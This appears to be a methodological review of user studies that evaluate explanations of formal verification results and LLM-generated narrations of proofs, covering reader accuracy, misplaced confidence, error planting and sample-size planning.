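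In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) asked 13 engineers at the car-parts company Bosch to diagnose two faulty system designs. In each design, the specifications of the parts didn't guarantee the specification of the whole. The engineers first diagnosed an airbag system using a model checker's output. Within the next fifteen days, they diagnosed a power steering system using an automatically generated explanation, which named the conflicting specifications in structured English, highlighted the faulty state, and gave the value that a variable should have had.

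| Engineers, out of 13 | Model checker's output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated it easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Found both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Found all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Found only some of them | 1 | 4 |
| Gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Described the correct behavior | 4 | 7 |
| Agreed that it saves time | 6 | 13 |

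The engineers' opinions of the explanation were better than their performance. At least three rated it easy to understand but didn't propose a correct fix, and all 13 agreed that it made them more confident that they really understood the problem.

Some of the tasks were easier than they sound. The explanation printed the names of the conflicting specifications, so an engineer could identify them by copying. Engineers who read the model checker's output had similar help, because the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specification by hand. Asking for the reason for the conflict and how to fix it is a better test, because engineers could not copy either answer.

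The experiment had no control group. All participants used the explanation second, after some practice, and knew that colleagues had developed it, which could have made it look better. But the power steering system was the harder of the two, which should have made the explanation look worse. The net effect is unknown.

The sample is also too small to be conclusive. The number of engineers who found every inconsistent specification rose from four to nine. Even if nobody did worse the second time, meaning five improved and eight stayed the same, chance alone would produce a change this one-sided about 6% of the time.

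The engineers worked remotely and could take breaks, so the researchers could not time them reliably, and the published results on speed are opinions. Kaleeswaran and colleagues' review of counterexample explanations describes an experiment by Barbon and colleagues in which 17 developers spent less time on shortened counterexamples than on full ones. But a false explanation can also save time if the reader believes it and stops looking, so researchers should report time together with accuracy.

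Most of the tasks from Bosch would suit an LLM narrator. I​f the same people use both formats, half of them should start with each, and the two systems should swap places as well. The questions should also go beyond what the text states. For the railway crossing, a reader could answer "When did the sensor fail?" by copying. "Would the gate have been down in time if the sensor had failed only in state 1?" requires an understanding of the delay. (It would have been.)

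### Finding the mistake

Another approach is to give people something that may be wrong and see whether they notice. *CE-MRS* (2024) did this with plans for a team of emergency robots: a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance. Each participant saw six plans in random order, four of them with planted errors, and judged whether each was correct. Participants who suspected an error could propose a different assignment of robots and get an explanation comparing the two.

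Including correct plans is essential, but so is their proportion. Because four of the six plans were faulty, a reader who rejected every plan would be right 67% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, as they would for an LLM judge. Each faulty plan also contained five errors, whereas an LLM narrator's text might contain only one.

To test a narrator's explanations, errors should be planted in the text, and readers should not see the formal source. If they had the source, they would be proofreading the text against it, which few of the intended readers could do. Without the source, however, readers cannot find some errors, such as a plausible but false claim that the controller lowered the gate when the sensor failed.

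A low detection rate for errors of this kind would show how much readers depend on earlier checks, not that they were careless. Researchers could then measure the consequences by asking readers which rule they would change.

### Students who know what the text should say

The readers in the *LeanSide* study had an unusual advantage because the text described their own work. LeanSide translates a student's proof into Lean and checks it. An LLM narrator then puts Lean's version of each step back into English, without access to what the student wrote. The researchers analyzed two-hour sessions with 23 students from a university linear algebra course.

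The students submitted 137 proofs. Experts judged 56 fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 incomplete but free of errors. LeanSide marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and four as incomplete, more than a quarter in total. It very rarely accepted a faulty or incomplete proof.

The figures for single steps look much better. LeanSide rejected only 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or 4%. But proofs averaged between eight and nine steps. At 4% per step, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would contain a wrongly rejected step if the errors were independent. The actual figure was 20%, perhaps because the errors clustered in certain proofs. Predictions of reading difficulty that multiply single-step values could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

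The students were good at judging the system's feedback and translations. They agreed with the experts on 99% of the inaccurate feedback and 91% of the accurate feedback, and on 83% of the unfaithful translations and 87% of the faithful ones. But faithful translations were far more common, so if the students had judged every step at these rates, they would have caught about 33 of the 40 unfaithful translations and wrongly objected to about 145 of the 1,115 faithful ones.

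People reading about somebody else's proof would probably do worse, because they would have nothing to compare the text with. In 11 revisions, students found a small slip that LeanSide had silently repaired, because they noticed that the text differed from what they had written. A teacher who saw only the repaired text would not have learned about the slip.

A favorable verdict made students less careful. In three cases, students focused on the steps with error messages and missed an unfaithful translation in another step, usually because LeanSide had marked that step green. All three led to unproductive revisions. LeanSide makes students confirm that every translation matches what they meant before they submit a proof, but most left this until the end, when a mistranslation might already have caused confusing errors later in the proof.

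The students didn't always understand a verdict of "correct," either. One said the system "tells me it is correct, but I don't know how it is correct." After the researchers explained how to read the Lean code, another student learned from its comments that a step was true only because both sides came to zero. A third found that Lean had used the proof's conclusion to justify a step.

The error messages had a related problem. The experts judged that only 61 of 97 messages about single steps, and 3 of 13 about unfinished proofs, identified the mistake as a human collaborator would. Lean often failed on some small detail that the students had never thought of as a separate step. The narrator reported that detail faithfully, but a message at the wrong level of detail is still hard to use. Hints about what to do next were much clearer (11 of 13 passed) because they came from a library of results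 written at the level of the course.

The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people use such a system but not how much the system helps them. The students also came from one university, and many studied computer science. A follow-up could give half the students ordinary LLM feedback and have both groups explain a finished proof without help. To learn about narrators more generally, it should include readers who didn't write the proof.

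### Confidence in a wrong explanation

Before each check, LeanSide's students rated their confidence in the proof from 1 to 5. Students who had doubts didn't immediately become more confident when told the whole proof was correct. They became more confident as they confirmed that each translation matched what they had meant. Confidence should grow this way, but here it depended on the students having an original to compare with the translation.

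Other research on LLMs is less reassuring. *LeanSide* cites 2025 work by Sunnie Kim and colleagues to support the claim that fluent explanations make wrong conclusions especially hard to reject. It also cites Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) for the claim that people may become more confident after accepting incorrect advice. It is still unclear how strong these effects are for explanations of proofs and counterexamples.

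A text can have this effect even when it is true. One of LeanSide's students rejected a correct error message about the norm of a matrix, then searched for whether a non-square matrix can have a norm. An AI-generated answer began "Yes, you can", and the student took this as confirmation and stopped reading. The rest of the answer explained that this applied to particular kinds of norm, which the student discovered only after another error message prompted a second look.

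Researchers have to measure confidence and accuracy together to detect misplaced confidence. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) describes an experiment in which people assessed a robot's route. A control group of 49 saw the route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, while another group of 50 also got explanations. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into one score.

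A combined score can hide the problem if it covers correct and faulty texts together. Suppose readers gain their confidence rating in points for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. A plain text and a fluent text lead to the same answers, but the fluent text raises average confidence from 3 to 4:

| Texts | Right answers | Score, plain text | Score, fluent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 | 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4 |
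| Faulty | 30% | 3 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −1.2 | 4 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −1.6 |
| All, if 10% are faulty | 75% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The fluent text got the better overall score, although nobody understood any more than before and readers of the faulty texts became more sure of their wrong answers. Researchers should therefore report results for correct and faulty texts separately.

### How many readers, and how many texts?

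*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) has a useful study design for comparing an LLM with a rule-based system. The researchers randomly assigned participants to template-based or LLM-mediated explanations of a planning problem, with 65 and 66 people left in the two groups after filtering. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5, depending on the quality of their best plan, which gave them a reason to use the explanations well.

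The filtering could affect the comparison. It removed people who didn't finish, never used the explanations, or never reached a solvable version of the problem. If one kind of explanation leads more people to give up, removing those people makes that kind look better. A study of narrators should include everyone who starts in its analysis.

A standard formula gives the number of readers needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, when shares p and q of the two groups answer correctly, each group needs about

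n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

| Correct in one group | Correct in the other | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 69% | 23 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |
| 75% | 83% | 403 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,248 |

The first row corresponds to the improvement at Bosch, from 4 to 9 out of 13. With groups of about 65, a study can detect a difference like 50% against 73%. That may be enough to compare an LLM's explanation with raw model-checker output, but the difference between two decent explanations will usually be smaller.

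A study samples explanations as well as readers. If a hundred people read the same LLM explanation, the result applies only to that explanation. Researchers could take 40 traces, generate five explanations for each, and distribute all 200 among the readers without discarding the bad ones.

An ordinary sample of a narrator's texts may contain too few errors to study. If a tenth of the texts are faulty, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no faulty ones. Researchers can solve this by planting errors, as long as they also estimate the narrator's natural error rate and weight the results accordingly.

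Suppose 90% of an LLM narrator's texts are faithful, and readers answer correctly 90% of the time after a faithful text and 20% of the time after a faulty one. Overall, they answer correctly 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time. Suppose also that a rule-based narrator is always faithful, but so tedious to read that its readers answer correctly only 75% of the time. The LLM narrator's readers do better on average, and a study would need about 400 readers in each group to show the difference.

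Of every 100 readers given the rule-based narrator's texts, 25 answer wrongly, all because they failed to follow a correct text. With the LLM narrator, 17 answer wrongly, of whom nine misunderstood a correct text and eight read a faulty one. Readers who get lost in a tedious explanation may well ask a colleague for help, but the eight who read a faulty text have less reason to, since the explanation seemed clear.
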